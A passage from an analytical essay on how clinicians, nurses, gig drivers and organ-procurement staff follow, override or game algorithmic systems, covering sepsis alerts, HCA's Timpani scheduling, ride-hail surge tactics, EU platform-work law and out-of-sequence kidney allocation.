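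A more sensitive model wouldn't help much. If it caught all 41 cases with the same false-alarm rate, four in five flagged patients would still not have sepsis. Reducing false alarms helps more, but the gain is limited because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the false-alarm rate was only 4 percent, but sepsis occurred in 1.8 percent of the encounters studied, so 20 percent of flagged encounters involved sepsis.

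These calculations count each patient once, as many validation studies do, but staff may see repeated alerts for the same patient because the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Counting individual alerts, Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 of them to catch one case that develops within the next 12 hours, with the highest figure at Michigan. If a proper check takes five minutes, 35 checks take almost three hours. A hospital might consider three hours of nursing worthwhile to catch sepsis early, but a nurse with six patients must take that time from other patients' care. So she glances at the screen and moves on, even though a flagged patient at Michigan is about three times as likely as the average patient to have sepsis.

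An alert is even less useful to a clinician who already suspects sepsis, which was a weakness of Epic's original model. In Houston in 2023, 7,183 patient encounters had an alert, and sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of them, or 7.6 percent. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and Ostermayer and colleagues report a median warning time of zero minutes. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggests why the model could still look accurate. The model performed well when researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatments for sepsis, but by then their doctors already suspected it. Mirugwe reports that one measure of the model's accuracy fell from 87 percent to 63 percent when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to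 53 percent when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

The second version gives more useful warning. At the four health systems in the 2026 study, its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order that showed a clinician suspected sepsis. Ignoring these alerts could therefore harm patients more than ignoring the old ones did. But the health systems changed only the model behind the alerts, so a nurse who had learned to dismiss the old pop-ups had little visible reason to treat the new ones differently. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would substantially reduce the number of alerts, but the remaining ones would still have a low PPV.

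Even the PPV depends partly on compliance. The 2026 study counted a case as sepsis only if the patient had a culture and antibiotics. A correct alert therefore counts as a false alarm if the doctor dismisses it and never treats the patient, while a doubtful alert may count as a success if the doctor responds by ordering both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels after the new model arrived, which is reassuring, though the old model's alerts had already been influencing doctors. Retraining a model on such records creates another problem, which belongs under learning systems.

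### Sepsis Watch and the nurses who made the calls

After its pop-up failed, Duke put a nurse between the software and the doctor. Its next system, Sepsis Watch, worked as follows in the emergency department:

1. A deep-learning model calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour.
2. An iPad app shows patients with a risk score above 60 percent in red and those who already meet the criteria for sepsis in black.
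3. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team checks the app and telephones the emergency doctor about each of these patients.
4. The doctor decides whether to treat for sepsis. If so, the nurse uses the app to track the treatment until it is complete. If not, she moves the patient to a list of screened cases.

At the red threshold, the PPV was 20 percent, so most red patients were false alarms. The designers had a few trained nurses sort through them, which spared the doctors the pop-ups. The nurses had no authority to diagnose sepsis, but they had to persuade a doctor to consider it based on a score that nobody could explain. The designers had chosen not to prioritise explanations, partly because experts often disagree about who has sepsis.

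Elish and Watkins (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, and Sendak and colleagues report that some doctors met the calls with indifference or suspicion, and describe how the nurses adapted. The fieldwork Sendak and colleagues report included 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," the nurse Dina Sarro says of the doctors' questions in the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* (2020). The nurses began to leave the app and read the patient's full chart before calling, so they could present the case and answer questions. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, they also drew on what they knew about the team's schedules and thought carefully about how to talk to doctors who outranked them.

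The design team hadn't planned any of this. Elish and Watkins call it repair work, meaning the labour of mending working relationships that a new system disrupts, and argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue it. This deviation adds work, whereas most of the barcode workarounds saved it. A doctor who agreed to treat a patient was responding to a nurse's summary of the chart as well as to the score, so an adherence rate calculated from these calls would reflect both the nurse and the model. A company licensed the model in July 2019, but the software doesn't come with nurses who know a hospital's doctors and read charts before they call.

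The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed Sepsis Watch, says Duke has doubled its compliance with the three-hour part of Medicare's sepsis treatment protocol since the system went live in November 2018. This before-and-after comparison can't show how much the predictions contributed. Duke's clinicians had thought from the start that most treatment failures came from poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses, and much of the app was for tracking treatment, so a nurse with a checklist might have produced part of the gain without any model.

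### TREWS and the confounding of compliance

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, prompts clinicians to open a page in the patient's record and enter an evaluation of each alert. At clinicians' request, the designers made it alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, which reduces false alarms but shortens the warning time somewhat. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) reports 31,591 alerts from 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89 percent of the alerts, 53 percent within one hour and 73 percent within three. They confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated. That share is far higher than the PPVs at Michigan or Houston, but it relies on clinicians' own judgment.

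Adams, Henry and colleagues published the main study of patient outcomes in 2022. They analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, and compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) reports that, after statistical adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the promptly confirmed group (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7 percent. An earlier Scientific American article presented this as the algorithm "cutting the condition's hospital mortality rate by 18 percent".

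The comparison doesn't establish that. Every patient in it had an alert, so it can't show what would have happened without TREWS. Nobody randomly assigned clinicians to respond early or late, either. Their response depended on the patient and the state of the ward, which also affect survival. An invented example shows how misleading this confounding can be. Suppose 600 of 1,000 flagged patients have obvious sepsis and 400 have an unclear picture, perhaps confusion without a fever. Ten percent of the obvious cases and 25 percent of the unclear ones die, whether or not clinicians confirm the alert promptly. Clinicians promptly confirm 80 percent of the obvious cases but only 40 percent of the unclear ones.

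| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, confirmed promptly | 480 | 48 | 10% |
| Unclear, confirmed promptly | 160 | 40 | 25% |
| **All confirmed promptly** | **640** | **88** | **13.8%** |
| Obvious, not confirmed promptly | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| Unclear, not confirmed promptly | 240 | 60 | 25% |
| **All not confirmed promptly** | **360** | **72** | **20%** |

Prompt confirmation appears to cut mortality by about six percentage points, even though it prevents no deaths. If a researcher knew which cases were unclear and analyzed them separately from the clear ones, the difference would disappear. But as with the Dutch barcode data, statistical adjustment can't account for unrecorded factors, such as a sign that a doctor noticed at the bedside or a ward so overstretched that all care was late.

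The comparison could also understate the benefit. If clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, the promptly confirmed group starts out sicker. Early antibiotics do help patients with sepsis, so some of the 3.3 points may well be real. But a hospital that ordered staff to confirm every alert within three hours couldn't count on the same gain, because some would click "confirm" without examining the patient. Suchi Saria, a senior author of *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021), also has a commercial interest as the founder and chief executive of Bayesian Health, a company that develops such algorithms.

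### Trials and newer deployments

Randomising the alert avoids much of this confounding. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026), a review, describes a trial by Scott and colleagues in which hospital sites switched on a visible septic-shock alert in random order. The analysis grouped all eligible patients by whether the alert was on, regardless of how staff responded. Early treatment rates were almost identical with and without the alert (39.0 and 38.9 percent), and neither shock nor the time to antibiotics changed materially. Because the trial measured the combined effect of the alert and the staff's response to it, the same result could come from good predictions that staff ignored or from poor ones that they followed.

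*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reports on two other randomised studies that found modest improvements. In an American emergency department, a sepsis flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours among 598 patients. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients. The pharmacist had a chance to act if the doctor dismissed the flag, but the trial can't separate the effect of the message from that of the flag. In a Thai hospital, 60.1 percent of patients received antibiotics within an hour without an alert, so the alert had little delay to remove. It raised that share to 68.4 percent and cut the median time from 50 to 46 minutes.

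Observational studies tend to report better results. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found a 19 percent lower risk of death with alerts. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports a 14 percent relative reduction in hospital deaths among flagged patients, who were also 35 percent more likely to receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour. Hospitals often improve training and staffing when they install an alert, so these figures may partly reflect those changes.

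Newer deployments don't always record what staff did with the alerts. A Korean study of a cardiac-arrest alert, *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026), found that outcomes tended to improve more in patients with sepsis than in patients overall. After the system was introduced, staff also stepped up antibiotic treatment for flagged patients 2.6 hours sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers didn't measure whether staff acknowledged or followed the alerts, so they can't tell whether the alerts caused the improvement.

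When data on clinicians' responses are missing, researchers can compare patients just above an alert's threshold with those just below it. These patients are probably much alike, but only those above the threshold set off the alert. Gallo and colleagues, whose work also appears in the 2026 review of causal methods, used this comparison to study a general deterioration alert that prompted a nurse and a doctor to discuss the patient together. Near the threshold, the alert reduced escalation to more intensive care, the outcome they measured, by 10.4 percentage points. The comparison doesn't depend on which clinicians chose to respond, but it applies only to patients near the threshold and provides little information about the sickest.

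Another design uses a deterioration alert that calls the rapid response team automatically, without waiting for ward staff to decide. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study of one such alert by Nahass and colleagues. The hospital saw fewer inpatient deaths and more rapid response activations, though this too is an association and not a randomised result. A ward nurse can no longer stop the call by closing a pop-up, but the team still has to decide what to do when it arrives, and any false alarms now take up the team's time instead of the nurse's.

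## Automated shift schedules and ride dispatch

When a nurse trades a shift, she changes who is on the ward on two different nights, whereas dismissing a sepsis alert affects the care of one patient. She may not know what the schedule was meant to achieve on either night. Schedules and dispatch offers also determine when people sleep and how much they earn, so people who deviate from them often have a personal stake, which may conflict with the system's purpose or their colleagues' interests.

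### Timpani at HCA Healthcare

HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital company in the United States, schedules nurses with Timpani, which it developed with the data company Palantir. According to HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), the software takes in nurses' preferences, their competencies and the scheduling rules, then runs millions of scenarios to find the best schedule for a unit. One aim is the right mix of experience and professional licences on each shift, which HCA says nurses asked for. Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules* adds that the software uses forecasts of patient numbers and that a manager reviews the schedule.

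Timpani started at nine sites in 2023, and HCA expected it to reach more than 100 by the end of 2025. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story, gives the company's latest figure as more than 130 hospitals.

HCA's main claim for Timpani is that it saves managers time. In 2023 its staff said the time needed to prepare schedules had fallen from 10 to 20 hours a month to one. In *HCA Healthcare's strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence*, Schlosser, HCA's chief transformation officer, gives a more modest figure of two to three hours per scheduling cycle at one site. In an interview for KFF's *AI at Scale* (2026), he called Timpani "a great piece of software" but also "maybe a little bit of a cautionary tale".

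In October 2026, the trade press article *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) reported nurses' complaints about ignored shift preferences and worries about staffing at several locations. In November, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026). The study opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose day combines the experiences of real ones. She arrives for a night shift she had asked not to work, after a week of trying and failing to find anyone on staff who could override the scheduling system. Real nurses in the study described six shifts in a row, disregarded requests for leave, and a schedule that left an intensive care unit badly short of staff.

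These accounts come from a small and one-sided sample. A Chinese news summary, 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), says Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses. All of them belonged to National Nurses United, a union that is campaigning against Palantir's role at HCA. Wells and Park acknowledge they can't tell how common these experiences are. HCA replied that the opinions of 16 union members are no basis for judging the software, which it said had saved nursing managers a great deal of time.

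HCA's evidence is no more independent. The company says, for example, that the schedules met 98 percent of nurses' requests for particular days off. Even if that is right, many of the complaints could also be true. If 500 nurses at a hospital each ask for four days off, 2 percent of their requests is 40 unwanted shifts. A run of six shifts also wouldn't affect the figure if the nurse hadn't asked for any of those days off. The public evidence on Timpani consists of interviews, focus groups, a union's statements and a company's own figures. None of it compares patients or staff on similar wards with and without the tool.

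### Who can change the schedule

HCA says that nursing leaders make the final decision. National Nurses United's *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026) claims that Timpani moves staffing decisions from local managers to a central office in Nashville. Both could be partly true, because scheduling involves deciding both how many nurses a shift needs and which nurses will work it. A manager may be able to swap nurses between Tuesday and Thursday but not to increase the number working on either day.

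The time savings also limit how much a review can achieve. If a unit has 40 nurses who each work 13 shifts a month, a manager who spends one hour on the schedule has about seven seconds for each of the 520 assignments. She will sensibly look only at problems she knows about or that the software flags, so she may approve six shifts in a row for one nurse without noticing. At TriStar Hendersonville, one of the first hospitals to use Timpani, the director Chesaney Leach promised her team that she would review the schedules for accuracy. Her promise shows that local review can happen, but not how often managers elsewhere change anything.

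HCA's figures for time saved count managers' hours but not the time nurses spend trading shifts or appealing them. If each of the 40 nurses spends 20 minutes a month messaging colleagues about a trade, the total is more than 13 hours, about as much as the manager saved. Nurses also traded shifts under an older manual schedule, and Timpani's mobile app may make such changes quicker, so automation could have increased or reduced the time nurses spend on them. Measuring the difference would require nurses' hours from before and after scheduling was automated.

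Some nurses have tried to change how hospitals use these systems. In October 2024, nurses at 17 HCA hospitals ratified contracts with safeguards on AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses push back on healthcare tech*. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reported that nurses planned to protest in Tampa on 2 December 2026 to demand that HCA end its Palantir contracts. The nurses claim the app is meant to cut staffing.

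Open refusal worked faster at UNC Health in North Carolina. *The Gig Is Up* (Still, 2026) reports that in July UNC invited 4,000 nurses to pick up extra shifts through a program called BidShift, for a premium of about $10.50 an hour. UNC had been paying most nurses roughly $13 an hour to fill gaps. It dropped the plan after an outcry on social media. The shifts were optional, so nurses could decline them without breaking any rule. A nurse with a compulsory shift has to work it, get it changed or trade it.

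### How reasonable swaps undo a skill mix

Suppose a ward needs three nurses each night, at least one of them senior. Saturdays are busier, so the software schedules two senior nurses on Saturday and one on Sunday. In the invented roster below, the senior nurses' names are in bold.

| | Saturday night | Sunday night |
|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | **Ana**, **Ben**, Cara | **Dev**, Ella, Finn |
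| Only Ana and Ella swap | Ella, **Ben**, Cara | **Dev**, **Ana**, Finn |
| Only Ben and Finn swap | **Ana**, Finn, Cara | **Dev**, Ella, **Ben** |
| Both pairs swap | Ella, Finn, Cara | **Dev**, **Ana**, **Ben** |

Ana, a senior nurse, wants to go to a wedding on Saturday, so she swaps shifts with Ella, a junior nurse. She checks the schedule, sees that Ben, who is also senior, will be there, and concludes that the ward will be safe. Ben has a sick child and swaps with Finn, another junior nurse, after seeing Ana's name on the schedule. Either swap alone would leave a senior nurse on both nights. Together they leave three junior nurses on Saturday, the busier night, and three senior nurses on the quieter one. Every shift still has three nurses, so a manager who checks only the number of staff will find nothing wrong.

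The adherence rate doesn't reveal the problem either. After both swaps, two of the software's six assignments are unchanged, so the rate is 33 percent. If Ana had swapped with Dev and Cara with Finn, the rate would also be 33 percent, but Saturday would still have two senior nurses and Sunday one. The loss depends on which people work together each night, so a model that treats each nurse's compliance separately won't capture it. If senior nurses are more likely to want Saturdays off, their swaps will tend to weaken the same night.

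A ban on swaps would protect the mix only if everyone turned up. Ben might call in sick to look after his child, which would leave the ward with two nurses. Swaps can also improve a schedule, as when an exhausted nurse gives her sixth shift in a row to someone who has rested. A better safeguard is to check each proposed swap against the current roster. Once Ana and Ella had traded, the check would stop Ben's swap with Finn and could suggest he trade with Dev, the senior nurse on Sunday, instead. But this works only if nurses record their trades before the next pair trades. If Ana and Ella arrange theirs by text message but don't tell the manager until Saturday afternoon, the check on Ben's swap will use an outdated roster.

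### Schedule changes in shops

A retail experiment provides better evidence on the effects of changing schedules, although it didn't isolate the effect of managers' edits. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in 28 Gap clothing stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas, some of which were randomly assigned to adopt practices that made shifts more stable. Managers kept start and finish times more consistent and gave people more similar shifts from week to week. Some part-time employees got a soft guarantee of minimum hours, and staff could use an app to trade shifts without going through a manager. Some stores also received extra staff at selected times.

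The changes raised median sales by 7 percent and labour productivity by 5 percent. Sales could have fallen if the fluctuating schedules had matched customer demand well, so the result suggests that the schedule that fits a forecast most closely may not be the best one. Because the stores adopted the practices together, it is unclear how much the shift-trading app contributed or whether it would have helped on its own.

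The project also found that much of the instability in schedules came from headquarters, which changed promotions late, sent inaccurate delivery information or arranged visits by senior executives. Managers changed shifts at short notice in response. If a manager learns on Tuesday that a delivery will arrive on Thursday, it is sensible to change Thursday's shifts, because the manager has information that the scheduling system lacks. Earlier and more accurate delivery information would remove the need for the change, whereas a limit on edits would leave the store with too few people to unload the truck.

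Simply comparing edited with unedited shifts would give a misleading picture of whether managers' edits help on average, as in the TREWS study, because managers edit most when something has already gone wrong. Kesavan has also directly studied overrides in retail, but of decisions about stock rather than shifts.

### Drivers who decline and log off

Ride-hailing software makes a new decision for every trip. In the early versions of Uber and Lyft, a passenger's request went to a nearby driver, who had about 15 seconds to accept it. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) describes how Uber hid the destination until the driver had accepted. Drivers could refuse a trip, but they usually couldn't tell which trips were worth refusing. Uber expected them to accept a high share of requests, such as 80 or 90 percent, and could suspend or remove those who fell short.

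Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015), in *Working with Machines*, interviewed 21 drivers and 12 passengers and found that drivers avoided unwanted ride requests in several ways. Some logged off while crossing an area where they didn't want to pick anyone up, so that they wouldn't lower their acceptance rate by declining requests there. Others wanted a break during a promotion that paid drivers an hourly rate for staying online. They parked among other ride-hailing cars, where the software was more likely to send a request to someone else.

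Both tricks keep the acceptance rate high by avoiding requests. If a driver declines five trips to a neighbourhood, the log records five refusals, which the platform could use to work out which trips drivers avoid. If she logs off instead, the log shows only a gap, which could equally be a lunch break. Like the nurse who scans a copied wristband, a driver can improve her compliance figure while making the record less informative.

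*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research on algorithmic management, treats such tactics as part of a wider struggle over control. It argues that employers use algorithms to direct workers by restricting and recommending, to evaluate them by recording and rating, and to discipline them by replacing and rewarding. Uber, for example, restricts drivers by hiding the destination, records their acceptance rates, and replaces them by deactivating their accounts. The review calls workers' responses "algoactivism", which includes individual tactics such as refusing to cooperate as well as organising, public argument and legal action. The term fits both a driver's decision to log off and the HCA nurses' contracts and protests.

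It is less useful for judging a particular deviation, because resisting an unfair rule can look the same as trying to take a colleague's work. A driver who avoids a dangerous street protects herself, but if she avoids a whole neighbourhood because its residents are poor, passengers there wait longer.

### Raising the price together

Some tactics work only if enough people join in. Bloomberg reported in 2021 on #DeclineNow, a Facebook group of tens of thousands of couriers for the American food delivery company DoorDash. The group urged couriers to decline any order that paid less than $7. When one courier declines an order, the software offers it to another, and it may raise the pay if nobody takes it. The group hoped that mass refusal would lead the algorithm to offer more.

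A low-paying order is likely to be accepted even when most couriers would decline it. Suppose a $3 order is offered to ten nearby couriers in turn until someone accepts. If each has a 90 percent chance of declining, independently of the others, the chance that all ten decline is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If each declines half the time, it is about one in a thousand. Couriers who hold out lose income to the one who accepts. DoorDash's Top Dasher programme gave couriers a further reason to accept by offering benefits, such as easier access to working hours, in return for a high acceptance rate.

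Drivers can also raise fares by staying logged off. Surge pricing increases fares when passengers' requests outnumber the available drivers, which is meant to discourage some passengers and attract more drivers. For *Hands on the Wheel*, Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017) interviewed Uber drivers in London and New York and studied posts on a drivers' forum. In one exchange, a driver urged the others to stay logged off until the surge, explaining that less supply and high demand would cause one. Uber replied that the behaviour was neither widespread nor allowed, and that it had technical safeguards against it.

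In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA filmed ride-hail drivers working together to raise fares at Reagan National Airport. Shortly before a flight's passengers needed rides, drivers in the car park all switched off their apps. They waited a few minutes for surge prices to rise, then logged back on to collect the higher fares. The drivers said they did it because their ordinary pay was too low.

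An airport suits this tactic because the drivers can see one another and passengers arrive in groups. Across a whole city, a driver who stays online can take the trips the others give up. Neither report measures how often drivers succeed or how much passengers pay as a result.

The software counts only logged-on drivers as supply, so it can miss a car park full of drivers who have logged off. The resulting surge pricing may draw more drivers to the airport from places that need them. Passengers pay a premium for a shortage that doesn't exist, which makes this strategic gaming even if every driver has a contractual right to go offline. That right also makes the practice hard to stop, since a platform can't easily distinguish an agreed log-off from drivers independently taking breaks at the same time.

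### Phones in the trees

Gaming can also benefit some workers directly at others' expense. *Amazon Drivers Are Hanging Smartphones in Trees to Get More Work* (Soper, 2020) describes phones hung near Whole Foods shops and an Amazon delivery station in the Chicago area. Drivers for Amazon Flex, the company's gig delivery service, were competing for orders that had to go out quickly, and phones close to the pick-up point had an advantage. Drivers synchronised their own phones with the ones in the trees and waited nearby. They also used software that continuously monitored Amazon's dispatch system, which gave them a head start of a fraction of a second.

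The order still reaches the customer, and Amazon may not notice any delay. But drivers who wait in the car park without hanging a phone in a tree get less work and cannot find out why. Amazon told drivers who complained that it would investigate but might not be able to tell them the outcome. Members of #DeclineNow, by contrast, hoped to raise pay for everyone.

In Jakarta, drivers for the ride-hailing company Gojek falsified their locations with unofficial apps called *tuyul*, named after a spirit in Indonesian folklore that steals money for its owner (Qadri 2021, in *Motherboard*). A driver using one can appear to be outside a busy railway station while resting in the shade some distance away. Drivers did this because popular pick-up points were crowded and often had nowhere to park. But a false location gives the software a wrong estimate of how soon the driver can reach the passenger.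 When Gojek got better at detecting these apps and suspended drivers who used them, developers released versions that were harder to detect.

### Countermeasures and the next move

Punishing false locations led people to disguise them better, because appearing close was still rewarded. A platform can sometimes do better by changing what it rewards. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2022) analyses a change Uber made to drivers' surge pay. Originally, Uber multiplied the fare during a surge, which gave drivers a reason to decline short trips and wait for long ones.

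Suppose a driver normally earns 60 cents a minute, so a 10-minute trip pays $6 and a 50-minute trip pays $30. A surge doubles the fare but will end in ten minutes.

- If she takes the short trip, she earns $12, then works 40 more minutes at the normal rate for $24. Her total after 50 minutes is $36.
- If she takes the long trip, she earns $60 in the same 50 minutes.

She therefore has a good reason to decline the short trip, even though its passenger may have been waiting just as long. Suppose instead that the surge adds a flat $12 to any trip. The short trip then pays $18, which with the $24 that follows brings her total to $42, the same as the long trip pays. She no longer gains by declining either one, so the platform has less need to monitor her refusals.

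Garg and Nazerzadeh show that when surges come and go, a multiplier can't in general remove drivers' incentive to pick and choose trips, and that an additive payment comes much closer to doing so. Their theory informed the additive surge that Uber adopted. But the equality in the example depends on the chosen numbers, and a flat bonus doesn't prevent the airport tactic, because drivers who can create a surge by logging off together will still want to do so if it pays $12 a trip.

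Drivers had long objected to accepting trips without knowing the destination. In 2020 Uber began showing its California drivers the destination and expected fare in advance, and many then turned down most requests. Uber responded by restricting the feature in 2021. From the drivers' perspective, refusing unprofitable trips was the freedom Uber had advertised to them as independent contractors. But passengers had to wait while the software searched for a driver who would accept.

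Uber could use refusals to help identify unpopular trips, then pay more for them. Hiding the destination raises the adherence rate without making the trip more worthwhile for drivers, and those who feel cheated can still log off or cancel after accepting.

### Human review under European law

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, regulates how platforms such as Uber use automated systems to manage people. Most of its rules on these systems protect self-employed workers as well as employees. They require a platform to do the following:

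- A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm.
- The platform must explain decisions that an automated system took or supported, and provide a contact person with whom the worker can discuss them. For the most serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.
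- If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.
- At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, with the involvement of their representatives. The people who carry out this oversight need the competence, training and authority to override the system, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

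The requirement of authority is relevant to the dispute at HCA, where the company and the union disagree about what local managers can change. But the directive wouldn't settle that dispute even in Europe, because it applies to digital labour platforms and not to a hospital that schedules its own nurses.

In an earlier Dutch case, Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 that Uber hadn't shown the human involvement to be much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions under existing data protection law. A platform that checks for false locations or suspicious log-offs will sometimes accuse an honest driver, so a reviewer must be able to hear the driver's explanation and reverse the decision.

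Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until a country does so, its drivers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, because a directive binds governments. Some countries had acted earlier on part of the problem. Spain's 2021 "Rider Law", for example, requires companies to tell workers' representatives about the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions.

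Even full transposition would help more with some decisions than with others. A two-week deadline for review is useful to a driver who has lost her account, but not to one who has 15 seconds to accept a trip. That driver will still accept, decline or log off, and the platform will still have to interpret her choice.

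## Kidney offers made outside the algorithm's order

In the United States, an algorithm sets the order in which patients are offered a kidney from a deceased donor, and federal rules require staff to follow that order until someone accepts. In 2024, staff departed from it for more than one in five transplants of kidneys from deceased donors. DoorDash also offers each order to one courier after another, and couriers deviate by declining. With kidneys, the people making the offers deviate too, and a patient they skip may never find out.

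### The match run

About 94,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney at any time, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). Nonprofit organ procurement organisations find donors, recover the organs and place them with patients. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the policies they must follow, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network. Placing a kidney should work like this:

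1. An algorithm picks out the waiting patients who are compatible with the donor, for example in blood type.
2. It ranks them. Waiting time counts most, but children, patients whose antibodies would attack most kidneys, and patients near the donor also get priority. This ranked list is the match run.
3. The procurement organisation contacts the hospital of the first patient and offers the kidney for that patient.
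4. A doctor accepts or declines on the patient's behalf. If the doctor declines, the hospital gives a reason and the offer moves to the next patient.

The algorithm's fixed rules can identify only possible matches, so doctors often decline offers, perhaps because of the donor's age or the size of the organ. The system is designed to allow and record these overrides, which leave the order of patients intact. In allocation out of sequence, the procurement organisation skips patients without giving their doctors the chance to refuse.

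### How staff leave the order

The usual method is an open offer, in which staff choose a hospital and let it give the organ to any of its patients. *Organ transplant system 'in chaos' as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), a New York Times investigation carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes how a 15-year-old missed out on a donor kidney this way. Marcus Edsall-Parr, whose antibodies ruled out almost every donor, was first on the regular list for a kidney in exceptional condition. The kidney had gone to an Illinois hospital for a patient who needed several organs, but that operation fell through. Marcus's surgeon in Michigan had already told the procurement organisation, LifeGift, that he wanted the kidney and would collect it himself. LifeGift instead made an open offer to the Illinois hospital, where surgeons gave the kidney to a man 3,557 places further down the list. The kidney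 had been outside the donor's body for ten hours, and a kidney on a pump can last up to 48. LifeGift's chief executive said the organisation had acted in good faith to place the organ.

Some organisations routinely make exceptions to the algorithm's order. Mid-America Transplant in St. Louis began to require open offers once a kidney had been outside the body for 12 hours, then cut the limit to eight hours and later to six. Former employees in South Carolina described a spreadsheet of preferred doctors' phone numbers for staff too busy to work through the list, though their chief executive said the spreadsheet was only for organs at risk of going to waste. At least 16 hospitals have adapted by drawing up "hot lists" of patients to call when an open offer arrives.

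Staff who skip a patient are supposed to enter a bypass code. The table lists the five codes that the OPTN uses to identify allocation out of sequence, with the problems that its working group described in the OPTN's June 2025 letter to HRSA.

| Code | Reason it stands for | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 861 | Transport, distance or weather | Staff justify it in free text, which is hard to analyse |
| 862 | Urgent placement because of the donor's condition | Same as 861 |
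| 863 | An attempt at expedited placement, including pressure of time from the operating room or the family | Staff sometimes use it where 861 or 862 would fit better |
| 887 | Expedited placement through the software's own workflow | Only the software can enter it |
| 799 | Other | A catch-all that staff use inconsistently and increasingly often |

An accurate reason code records a deviation from the algorithm's order as an override. But many current and former employees told the Times that they phoned doctors directly, so the central system held no details of the offer. Several logged an open offer only if it succeeded, and others always gave "time constraints" as the reason, even when that was false. A false reason misleads anyone reading the log, much as a scan of a copied wristband does.

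According to the official descriptions of the codes, bypassed hospitals will see why they were skipped, but staff have 30 days to complete the record, so the explanation may come weeks after another patient has received the kidney. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) write in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* that skipped hospitals may not even know a kidney was available for their patients.

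### Two kidneys from one donor

Procurement organisations say they depart from the list when a kidney is of poor quality and many hospitals have refused it. This is hard to test because the standard quality score, the kidney donor profile index (KDPI), is rough. It runs from 0 to 100 percent, and a higher score means the kidney will probably work for a shorter time. To avoid this problem, Yu and colleagues compared the two kidneys from the same donor, which share the same age and medical history. If a hospital accepts one kidney through the ordinary list, the donor's health does little to explain why the other was offered outside it.

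The researchers began with 92,258 kidneys transplanted after match runs between 2020 and 2024. They searched the match runs for bypass codes and for free-text entries containing words such as "expedited" or "aggressive". If the first bypass code appears at position 100, and patient 30 receives one kidney and patient 150 the other, only the second kidney went out of sequence. More than 90 percent of the entries the researchers counted as bypasses carried code 863, which indicates little more than that staff were trying to place the kidney quickly.

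Out-of-sequence transplants rose from 328 in 2020 to 4,595 in 2024, when they made up 22.6 percent of deceased-donor kidney transplants. The number of kidney pairs with one placed in sequence and the other out of sequence grew fastest, from 97 in 2020 to 1,698 in 2024. In 2020, 15 procurement organisations split pairs in this way, and by 2024 all 56 did. The median KDPI of the out-of-sequence kidneys in these pairs was 54 percent in 2020 and 55 percent in 2024.

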